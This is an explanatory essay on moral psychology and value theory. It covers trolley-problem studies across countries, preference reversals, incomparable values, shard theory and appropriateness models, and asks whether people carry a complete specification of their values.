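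Suppose 20 people fish in a lake, and the fish will die out if more than seven of them use a new hook. If only three want the hook, all three can use it safely, but if all 20 want it and use it, they would destroy the fishery. Under Levine and colleagues' model, using the hook is therefore acceptable in the first case and wrong in the second, even for someone who would be the only one to use it. A utilitarian who looks only at the effects of that one person's act has no reason to distinguish the two cases.

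Levine and colleagues gave people variants of this problem. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), a review of research on agreement-based moral reasoning, both adults and children made judgments consistent with asking what would happen if everybody did the same thing. The review connects this reasoning with Kant, and also with Rawls and Scanlon, because it resembles working out what everyone could agree to.

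The fishing model concerns how much harm would follow if everyone *felt free* to do an act. This differs slightly from Kant's test, which on Korsgaard's interpretation concerns whether the act would still achieve its purpose. The fishing model easily handles one of the awkward cases for Kant, the plan to withdraw all one's savings on 15 April. If everyone merely felt free to do that, hardly anyone would choose that day, so the plan is harmless.

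Edmond Awad, Levine and colleagues also found that people don't treat the rule against cutting in line as absolute. One possible explanation is universalization, which means considering what would happen if everyone with the same reason felt free to cut. At a deli counter, few customers want only a napkin, so letting them all go first would delay the line by seconds. But nearly everyone would like to be served sooner, and if they all pushed in, there would be no line. People might reach the same verdicts by weighing the delay against the benefit, without universalizing. The fishing problem is better evidence for universalization because one person using the hook harms nobody.

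### Trolleys in other countries

Most of these studies tested people in the United States or professional academics, who may not be typical. In 2020, Awad, Sohan Dsouza and colleagues published a study of how 70,000 people in 42 countries judged three trolley cases, Switch, Loop and Footbridge. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch and least willing in Footbridge, with Loop in between. People in many societies seem to respond to something about the extra track in Loop, which Thomson dismissed as unimportant.

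The share of people who approved of each sacrifice varied by country. Approval tended to be lower in countries where people find it hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggested that refusing to sacrifice someone shows others that a person is trustworthy, which may matter more where people can't easily replace a friend. This is plausible, but comparing countries can't establish it because they differ in many other ways. The participants were also visitors to a website, not a representative sample of each country's population.

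In a related 2022 study with participants in 45 countries, Bence Bago and colleagues found that people in Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries were all more reluctant to endorse a killing that involved pushing the victim. It was less clear whether intending the death made the same difference everywhere. They found no strong link between these judgments and how individualistic or collectivist a society was.

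A pattern found in so many countries is unlikely to come from one culture's laws or religion, but it could come from the evolutionary history that all humans share.

### From how people judge to what is right

McDonald and colleagues point out that psychological research can show that a way of forming moral beliefs is unreliable, to the extent that it responds to factors that both sides consider irrelevant. It can't show that a moral belief is justified, because that is a normative question. If someone would call it right to divert the boxcar after reading one story and wrong after reading another, at least one of those answers is mistaken, but the experiment can't show which. How much unreliability to tolerate is also a normative question, and McDonald and colleagues think the answer depends partly on how much harm the mistakes would do.

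Experiments show less when people disagree about which differences between cases are morally relevant. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, participants rated Push worse than Drop (5.3 versus 4.5 on average), although both use the victim's death to save the five. Peter Singer would probably take this as further evidence that an evolved aversion to close-range violence distorts moral judgment. Someone else might think it is worse to kill a person with one's own hands. Both could accept the study's results and still disagree about whether the participants made a mistake.

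It is also hard to classify whole experiments by whether the change they test is morally relevant. In 2013, Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich asked people about Bernard Williams's case of Jim, sometimes replacing "Jim" with "you". They reported that 53% of non-philosophers thought Jim was obliged to shoot, but only 19% thought they themselves would be. Among philosophers, the figures were 9% for Jim and 36% for themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong counts such a change as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's. The effect may not be real, since Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign of a similar one in philosophers or laypeople.

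Even a single word can change the question. O’Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people about 15 cases using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Someone whose answer changes with the word need not be inconsistent, because a person who does wrong through an honest mistake may not deserve blame.

Machery emphasises that what bears on a moral principle is what is true in the imagined case, not the fact that people judge it to be true. He also argues that philosophers can't defend using cases to test such principles. That conclusion may be too strong for judgments that barely change, like the one about Push. But their stability doesn't prove that they are correct. Slave owners might have given the same answer about slavery whatever the order or wording of the cases.

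## Whether people carry a complete set of values in their heads

If the wording of a question can change someone's moral judgment, they may have a complete set of values that they sometimes misread, or they may have an incomplete set and work out some of their values only when they have to choose.

A complete specification is a stored rule or ranking that already settles what a person values in every possible situation. If Malory had one, a theorist could in principle discover it by asking Malory about enough cases, and then write it down as a theory. Without one, some of the theorist's questions have no answer yet, and the theory would have to settle matters that Malory's values leave open.

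Psychologists, economists and philosophers have proposed several models of what people carry in their heads. The models differ in what a person stores, what the situation supplies, what the two produce together and what evidence would count against each model.

### Stored rankings and stored rules

Economists usually describe a person by a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number. The situation determines only which options are available, and the person picks the one with the highest number, or the highest expected number if the results are uncertain. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a function can represent anyone's preferences if those preferences meet a few conditions. These include transitivity and completeness, which requires that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent.

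Many economists claim only that people choose *as if* they had a utility function. The function would be a complete specification of a person's values only if the person actually stored it, which is a stronger claim. Contradictory preferences, or pairs of options that a person can't rank, would be evidence against that claim.

The legal scholar John Mikhail thinks people store rules rather than a ranking. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011) he develops Rawls's comparison between the moral sense and the sense of grammar. English speakers can recognise a badly formed sentence they have never heard, although few can state the rule it breaks. Mikhail argues that people similarly have an unconscious moral grammar. When they hear about a case, they work out what caused what, who was harmed, and whether the person acting intended the harm or only foresaw it. They then apply rules, including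 a ban on intentional battery and a version of the doctrine of double effect.

In Footbridge, pushing the man is a battery used as a means of saving the five, so the grammar forbids it. In Switch, the workman's death is a side effect, so the grammar permits turning the trolley. Most people in Mikhail's experiments gave these verdicts, and few could explain them. People in 42 countries approved of turning the trolley more than pushing the man, which also fits his theory.

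Other results fit Mikhail's account less well. People judge Push worse than Drop, although the victim's death is a means in both. Mikhail can reply that speakers who know a grammar still make slips, so a few odd verdicts don't show that the rules are missing. This is reasonable as long as there is independent evidence that the verdicts are slips. Even if Mikhail is right, his grammar covers only which acts are permissible. It doesn't settle how much Malory values music compared with friendship, so it isn't a complete specification of Malory's values.

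### Preference reversals

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment that is hard to reconcile with a stored ranking. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

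The subjects first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Of 173 subjects, 127 (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Suppose Malory chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but would sell the safe bet for $3.50 and the long shot for no less than $5. Judging by the prices, the long shot is worth $1.50 more to Malory than the safe bet. If Malory based both the choice and the prices on one ranking, at least one of them doesn't match that ranking.

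Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed experiments to show that the effect came from poor methods, such as weak incentives, but in 1979 they reported that the effect persisted.

The usual explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds. When they choose between bets, the odds matter more. On this view, people construct a preference by combining some stored beliefs and habits with the kind of question they face.

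Someone who thinks people have stored rankings can say that pricing a bet is difficult and that the prices are simply mistakes. That may be right about bets, because nearly everyone wants more money and we can check whether a price helps them get it. It is less convincing when we have no independent way to tell which of two conflicting answers is the mistake. In a 1998 study by Kahneman and colleagues, people largely agreed about how outrageous a company's behaviour was, but the punitive damages they awarded were erratic. They seem to have had fairly stable moral judgments but no stored rule for converting outrage into dollars.

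There is good evidence that people construct some of their preferences, but it doesn't show that they construct all of them. Someone who has drunk tea and coffee for thirty years can probably just remember which they prefer.

### Values that apply only to some comparisons

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that such inconsistencies arise because people have no single scale of value. In their account, people compare options only with respect to a "covering value", such as how good someone is at research, and each covering value is useful only for some comparisons.

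Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two candidates for a job. Candidate A is the better researcher, but candidate B is the better teacher. A has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10, while B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown think there is no further scale of "academic quality" that determines whether A's 22 extra points of h-index outweigh B's 3 extra points of teaching.

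Trade-offs can still be made within one covering value, such as teaching ability. Suppose that teaching ability rises by 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extraversion, and by 0.4 for each standard deviation of conscientiousness. A candidate who is one standard deviation more extraverted than a rival and one standard deviation less conscientious will be the better teacher by 0.3 standard deviations. The weights for research would be different, and we could not compare them with the weights for teaching.

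If scores on different covering values can't be added, people can use only the order in which the options come on each. Walasek and Brown show what may then happen with three imaginary apartments, ranked from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

| | Location | Rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Apartment 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Apartment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Someone comparing three apartments by location, size and rent may find that Apartment 1 beats Apartment 2 on location and size, Apartment 2 beats Apartment 3 on location and rent, and Apartment 3 beats Apartment 1 on rent and size. If they prefer whichever apartment wins on most criteria, they will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. In another example with seven rankings, Apartment 1 has the best total when all three are available, but Apartment 3 beats it if Apartment 2 is removed. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every reasonable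 way of combining voters' rankings risks such problems, and his theorem also applies to one person combining several rankings.

The tables illustrate the theory and aren't data. Direct evidence is more limited. In experiments by Deparis and colleagues, people chose between apartments that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. Those who were given the option to say they "cannot compare" the two did so almost 20% of the time, mostly in cases where they would otherwise have called themselves indifferent. Walasek and Brown expect some well-known inconsistencies to disappear if experimenters tell people which covering value matters, for example that a phone's battery life is the main concern. If the inconsistencies persisted, that would count against the theory.

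The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some trade-offs are easy. A pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would not hesitate to accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she could decide without a common scale by following a simple rule, such as ignoring very small risks. But she would presumably hesitate if the risk were one in ten, and find the decision harder still at one in two. The more closely people's choices follow the amounts at stake, the more their simple rules resemble a common scale.

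The theory also doesn't explain how people select a covering value. If a stored rule always determined whether teaching or research should decide an appointment, people would have a complete specification of their values. Walasek and Brown also limit themselves to everyday choices, like those between cameras or apartments, so it is unclear whether their account holds for loyalty and justice.

### Reasons before preferences

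*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong place to start, even when they are consistent. The paper criticizes the common practice of designing AI systems to satisfy human preferences, but its argument is about people. A preference only ranks one option above another. If we know only that Malory prefers one film to another, we don't know whether that is because it was funnier, more beautiful or just shorter, so we can't tell which of two new films Malory would prefer.

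They suggest that people first evaluate the options under several concepts, such as helpfulness or honesty, weigh the results against each other where they can, and then decide. Some of these evaluations take a lot of thought. To judge whether an act is helpful, for example, a person has to estimate what someone else is trying to do and whether the act gets them closer to it.

The weighing may fail if, for example, someone has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may find the two lives incomparable, as A and A+ are on one reply to Parfit's argument. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments which indicate that people do find some options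 incomparable. They have not tested their proposed three-stage model as a whole.

### Learned influences and learned roles

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI safety, proposed a more speculative account called shard theory. It describes a value as a learned influence on decisions, or shard, that becomes active in situations like those in which the person learned it. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard. When the baby later sees a juice pouch, the shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that have led to juice in the past. Other shards may make other plans more likely, and what the baby does depends on which shards are active and how strong they are.

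An adult would have many shards, including some that favour friends or keeping promises. They need not add up to a ranking of every possible outcome. The same person might be generous at a family dinner and ruthless in a salary negotiation because different shards are active, with no higher rule to settle which value is "real".

Pope and Turner doubt that genes could specify most values directly, since genes can't refer to concepts that a brain hasn't learned yet. Critics point out that political attitudes are partly heritable, but this is compatible with shard theory if genes influence how people learn rather than what they value. A more serious problem is that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to count shards or find one in a brain. Until someone does, almost any change in behaviour can be attributed to a different shard. Evidence that people's values carry over smoothly to situations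 unlike any they have met would count against the theory, but it does not yet predict how smoothly they should.

A theory from researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities gives society a larger role. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that people act differently with friends, with family and at the office. A newer version, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), models a person as having something like a large language model in the brain. A large language model predicts how a text continues. The person in effect asks, "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and acts on the prediction.

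In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so she probably eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she first asks herself when her next meal is and remembers a feast in an hour, she may eat nothing. If the banana were a plate, she wouldn't need to retrieve a memory to know that plates are inedible, because the network already contains that knowledge.

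Alice has therefore stored a trained network and some memories. The situation determines which memories she recalls, and the output is an action. Leibo and colleagues argue that she needs no built-in utilities, and that her preferences form as she goes along. But in the example, her memory that she likes apples functions much like a stored preference. The theory is better understood as allowing for some stored likes and dislikes but denying that people have a complete ranking.

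The researchers grant that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same facts, but claim that theirs is simpler because it uses one mechanism and doesn't require anyone to specify a utility function. A network trained on most of a culture is not obviously simpler than a list of utilities. The theory does fit some existing findings. Expert bow makers among the Hadza of Tanzania did not know about some of the trade-offs in their own designs, and many justified a design by saying that it was the Hadza way. But because the theory is that people do whatever is a likely continuation, nobody can refute it unless the researchers specify the likely continuations in advance.

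| Model | What a person stores | What the situation supplies | What comes out | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility function | A number for every outcome | The options | A choice | Reversals and gaps in ranking | Much tested; fails in its simple form |
| Moral grammar | Unconscious rules | Facts about causes and intentions | A verdict on an act | Stable verdicts that break the rules | Tested, with mixed results |
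| Constructed preferences | Beliefs, habits and some likings | The kind of question and other cues | A preference | The same ranking however one asks | Well tested for bets and prices |
| Covering values | Several separate scales | Which scale matters | A choice on that scale | Consistent trade-offs between scales | A few direct tests |
| Shard theory | Learned influences | Cues that activate some of them | A plan | Values that carry over smoothly to new situations | Speculative |
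| Appropriateness | A trained network and memories | Cues about the role and setting | An action | Behaviour that a culture's patterns don't predict | Fits known findings; few tests of its own |

### Why counterexamples may not run out

The philosopher Christopher Suhler uses the psychology of concepts to explain why philosophers keep finding counterexamples. Philosophers usually look for theories that give necessary and sufficient conditions, such as features that all wrong acts share and no other acts have. Suhler argues that the concepts behind people's judgments don't have this structure. If so, a theory of this kind will always conflict with some judgments, and testing theories against cases can't succeed by its own standards.

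Psychologists have found that many everyday concepts work by resemblance to typical examples. People agree that a chair is furniture but disagree about bookends, and some change their answer when asked again later. Suppose people call an act wrong when it has at least two of four features: it hurts someone, deceives someone, breaks a promise or takes more than a fair share. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. A theory that all wrong acts involve deception will therefore have counterexamples, and so will a similar theory based on any of the other three features.

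Yet "at least two of the four" is itself a necessary and sufficient condition, and it matches every judgment. So the lack of a single feature common to all wrong acts isn't enough to support Suhler's conclusion. The conclusion also requires that the concept's boundary be blurred, or that the weight of each feature shift with the examples a person has in mind. The experiments on order and wording suggest that both happen to some extent. A utilitarian can still reply that utilitarianism is about which acts are wrong, not about the concept people use to pick them out, just as biologists could classify whales without asking what most people meant by "fish".

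Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, gives a different reason to expect trouble in unfamiliar cases. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so in everyday life we can call them strong. But the person with the strongest arms in a group rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, Finland does well when researchers measure happiness by asking people to rate their lives, while Latin American countries do well when they ask about positive emotions. Everyone can agree that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and still disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

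Alexander thinks moral rules behave in the same way, except that they separate much further. Compare two rules. By the pleasure rule, an act is right if it increases people's pleasure overall. By the wishes rule, an act is right if it fulfils more of people's wishes than it frustrates. Suppose the effects of four acts are as follows:

| Act | Effect on pleasure | Effect on wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a hungry person a meal | +5 | +4 |
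| Visiting a lonely neighbour | +3 | +3 |
| Stealing from a poor family | −6 | −7 |
| Forcing someone into Nozick's experience machine for life | +1,000 | −500 |

The rules agree about the first three acts, and we can suppose that they agree about everything else a child is likely to meet. A child who learns the word "right" from such examples might learn either rule. No further question about meals or neighbours would reveal which one, and two friends could follow different rules all their lives without noticing unless someone built the machine.

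Each friend could still have a complete specification. But Alexander suggests that even one person's moral sense may amount to "follow both rules". This works until the rules conflict, and then every option seems awful. He compares it to taking a train in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you are on, but after West Oakland the lines split and run to opposite ends of the map.

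A reader objected that if Alexander had no real moral system, he would feel indifferent about the extreme cases instead of horrified. Another answered that a person can have strong immediate reactions without a system that reconciles them. The second reader seems right, since we would expect someone who had learned both rules, but not which takes priority, to be horrified by both options.

Someone else proposed keeping all the rules that fit ordinary life and choosing the act whose worst score is least bad. The worst score for forcing someone into the machine is −500 and the worst for leaving them alone is 0, so we should leave them alone. The proposal is sensible, but it requires putting the rules on a common scale, and people would be adopting a new rule rather than applying one they already had.

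The AI researcher Richard Ngo concludes that some moral questions may have no definite answer. He argues that moral intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in small groups, under pressures that sometimes conflicted, so we shouldn't expect them to give consistent answers about enormous populations or redesigned minds. Moral concepts are also vague. There may be no exact point at which a mind becomes contented, just as there is none at which a table becomes a bench. An acceptable theory might therefore have to leave some important questions open, or switch between principles at a point that seems arbitrary.

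The impossibility theorems in population ethics show that people must give up one of several judgments. Ngo further claims that our values may not determine which one. One reply is that the answer is whatever a person would believe after ideal reflection. Ngo doubts that there is a single ideal version of anybody, because different ways of reflecting could lead the same person to different views. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues express a similar doubt about groups in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). They question the assumption that rational people would converge on one ethics if they had enough time and information, and they treat lasting disagreement as normal.

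Ngo presents his view with only moderate confidence, and it is much easier to accept for people who think moral claims are like tastes. If moral claims instead describe facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, questions about enormous populations may have right answers even though human values don't settle them. Ngo's argument would then show only a limit on what people's values can tell us about morality.

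### One function that takes context as an input

The main objection to the case against complete specifications is that behaviour can vary with context and still follow one fixed rule. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on in one room and off in another. Similarly, a person's values might be a single function whose inputs are the options and the context. For the bets, the function could work like this:

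| Context | Value of the safe bet | Value of the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between them | 2 | 1 |
| Naming a price | 1 | 2 |

This table contains no contradiction, because each context has its own ranking. Walasek and Brown allow that one could think of covering values as utilities that depend on context. Even Alice fits this description, because at any given moment her network and her memories determine how likely she is to do each thing in each situation.

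The objection is correct but incomplete. Varying choices alone don't show that no rule lies behind them, and people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, which suggests that some pattern does. But there are several replies to the objection.

One problem is that the claim is too easy to satisfy. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that we could explain this with a function that values apples more than oranges, or with one that gives a utility of 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and 0 to everything else. If functions this odd are allowed, no behaviour could count against the claim. The claim becomes testable when we limit what counts as context. For example, a function that takes only hunger and thirst as inputs can explain why Malory wants sorbet at noon and chips at six, but not why the order of two stories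 changes Malory's opinion of a lie.

A second reply is that behaviour can fit a function that nobody has stored. A thrown ball's speed and direction determine its path, but the ball contains no specification of where to land. Although a brain is far more complicated, its present state may similarly determine how a person would respond to any question. The person would then have a complete set of dispositions to respond, including some to make mistakes.

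The strongest reply seems to be that a function predicting everything Malory would do would include the effects of tiredness, prejudice and sensitivity to wording. Malory would not endorse all of these influences, and would probably want to remove the effect of story order but keep the effect of friendship. Someone has to decide which influences to remove, and Malory may have no settled view about many of them. So the function might give a theory that predicts people's judgments, but it would not by itself give one they would accept on reflection.

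A defender can answer that Malory's dispositions also determine how Malory would sort the good influences from the bad. Perhaps they do, but if the result would change with the order or the day of the sorting, the dispositions don't determine a single answer to that question either. Nobody has measured how often that would happen.

### What stays the same

People may still hold some lasting values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz has spent decades studying ten broad values, including benevolence (care for the people close to oneself), universalism (concern for everyone and for nature), security, tradition, achievement and power. In his questionnaires, people rate how important each value is as a guide in their lives, or how much they resemble someone who holds it.

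In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in dozens of countries tend to rank these values similarly, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. Individuals differ, but their priorities change slowly. Michele Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues followed young adults in Italy from about age 20 to 28 and found that most kept a broadly similar order. People often leave home, start work and form families during those years, so the result is good evidence that at least some of their priorities last.

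Questionnaires record what people report about their values, and people may overstate how much they value benevolence. The priorities they report also predict particular acts only modestly. More importantly, an order of priorities leaves most choices open. Suppose Malory consistently ranks benevolence above pleasure and has to choose between helping a friend move house and going to a concert. Helping would provide 5 units of benevolence, and the concert would provide 6 units of pleasure. If benevolence has a weight of 10 and pleasure 9, the concert scores higher, 54 to 50. If pleasure has a weight of 2 instead, helping the friend scores higher, 50 to 12. Both sets of weights are consistent with all of Malory's answers on the questionnaire.

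The prices people put on bets and the damages they award suggest that exact weights are the part of people's values that shifts most with the question asked. A defender of complete specifications can say that Malory also has exact weights, which the questionnaire is too crude to measure. But the evidence fits better with the view that people have lasting priorities and firm views about many familiar cases, without a settled sense of how much of one thing they care about they would give up for another.
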